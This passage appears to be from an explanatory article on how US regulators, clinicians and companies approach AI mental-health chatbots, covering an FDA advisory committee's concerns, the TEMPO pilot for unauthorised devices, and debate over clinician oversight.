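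Members listed "missed or misinterpreted harm signals" among the risks. They wanted trials to measure how often a device overlooks danger, and to compare the device with something better than a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used. They said a doctor should examine the patient before prescribing the device and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also suggested a button that would connect the patient to further help with a single tap.

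The minutes include no corresponding measure of false alarms, although Brooke Trainum, a policy director at a clinicians' association, told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts. A device that seldom misses danger could therefore be no safer in practice if it alerts the doctor every day.

The FDA then asked about selling the device without a prescription. The committee would consider this only for people with mild depression and a confirmed diagnosis. Members were far more worried about a version that diagnosed depression by itself, because diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts, which they believed current AI could not do reliably. They saw the greatest risk in a version that diagnosed and treated several conditions. For anyone aged 21 or under, they wanted large separate trials and were very uncomfortable with any use without a clinician.

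### No authorisation, but a way around it

The GAO reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026 that the FDA had not authorised a chatbot for mental health care. Two companies have advertised that the FDA designated their chatbots for faster review, but the designation doesn't guarantee approval.

A pilot programme called TEMPO lets some patients use unauthorised products. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may choose not to enforce certain rules, including the requirement for authorisation before sale, while a company collects data on real patients. The device must support clinician-supervised treatment and must not pose a potentially serious risk to health. The FDA expects the company to apply for authorisation eventually.

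Two of the first four companies in the pilot work in mental health, according to MedTech Dive. SonderMind offers an app for anxiety and depression, used alongside therapy or medication. Limbic, the company behind the "cognitive layer", offers Unpacked, in which an AI voice conducts 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians review each patient's progress, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. Illinois psychologists apparently can't offer Unpacked, because the state's Act bars licensed professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients.

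SonderMind's app is not meant for people who are suicidal, manic or psychotic. Excluding them protects them only if someone notices their condition, whether they have it at the start or develop it later.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is not draft guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to the agency's page on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

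One idea in the paper is to judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this in principle but warns that badly judged rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. On this scale, a program that drafts notes for a therapist to check would rank low, and a chatbot that decides by itself whether a caller is suicidal would rank high on both counts.

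### What clinicians, developers and patients' advocates want

Much of the argument at the FDA meeting was about whether "wellness" products differ from treatment. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, said that existing rules deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness tools, and that Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings.

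Zuckerman has the stronger argument on this point. The number of people who tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans shows that a product's label doesn't determine who confides in it. This doesn't mean every companion app should go through the same trials as a medical device, although Sneha Dave of the advocacy group Generation Patient wants the FDA to regulate companions as devices. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association asked for stronger evidence before and after release, and a public list of FDA-cleared mental health tools.

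The speakers also disagreed about when companies should have to prove that a product is safe. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted rigorous trials first and opposed children's use of autonomous AI therapy until it had proved safe and effective in adults. He feared that companies would use FDA authorisation as a shield against people they had harmed. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, warned against rigid rules that limit a product to one diagnosis or to prescription use. He thought that because models change quickly, developers should keep testing their own systems while the FDA audits their methods. Two speakers from MIT wanted independent researchers and patients to be able to run such tests too, including simulated crises.

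Almost everyone who spoke about clinicians wanted them to stay involved, but involvement can mean very different things. Illinois requires the professional to conduct the therapy. At Limbic, the AI conducts it and a clinician remains responsible. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says this lets the company support far more patients. A committee member asked how regulators could stop companies from meeting a requirement for clinician involvement with too few staff. Chase Chick, who runs the AI company Gray Sky AI, answered that the rules should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and hold them accountable if they can't keep up.
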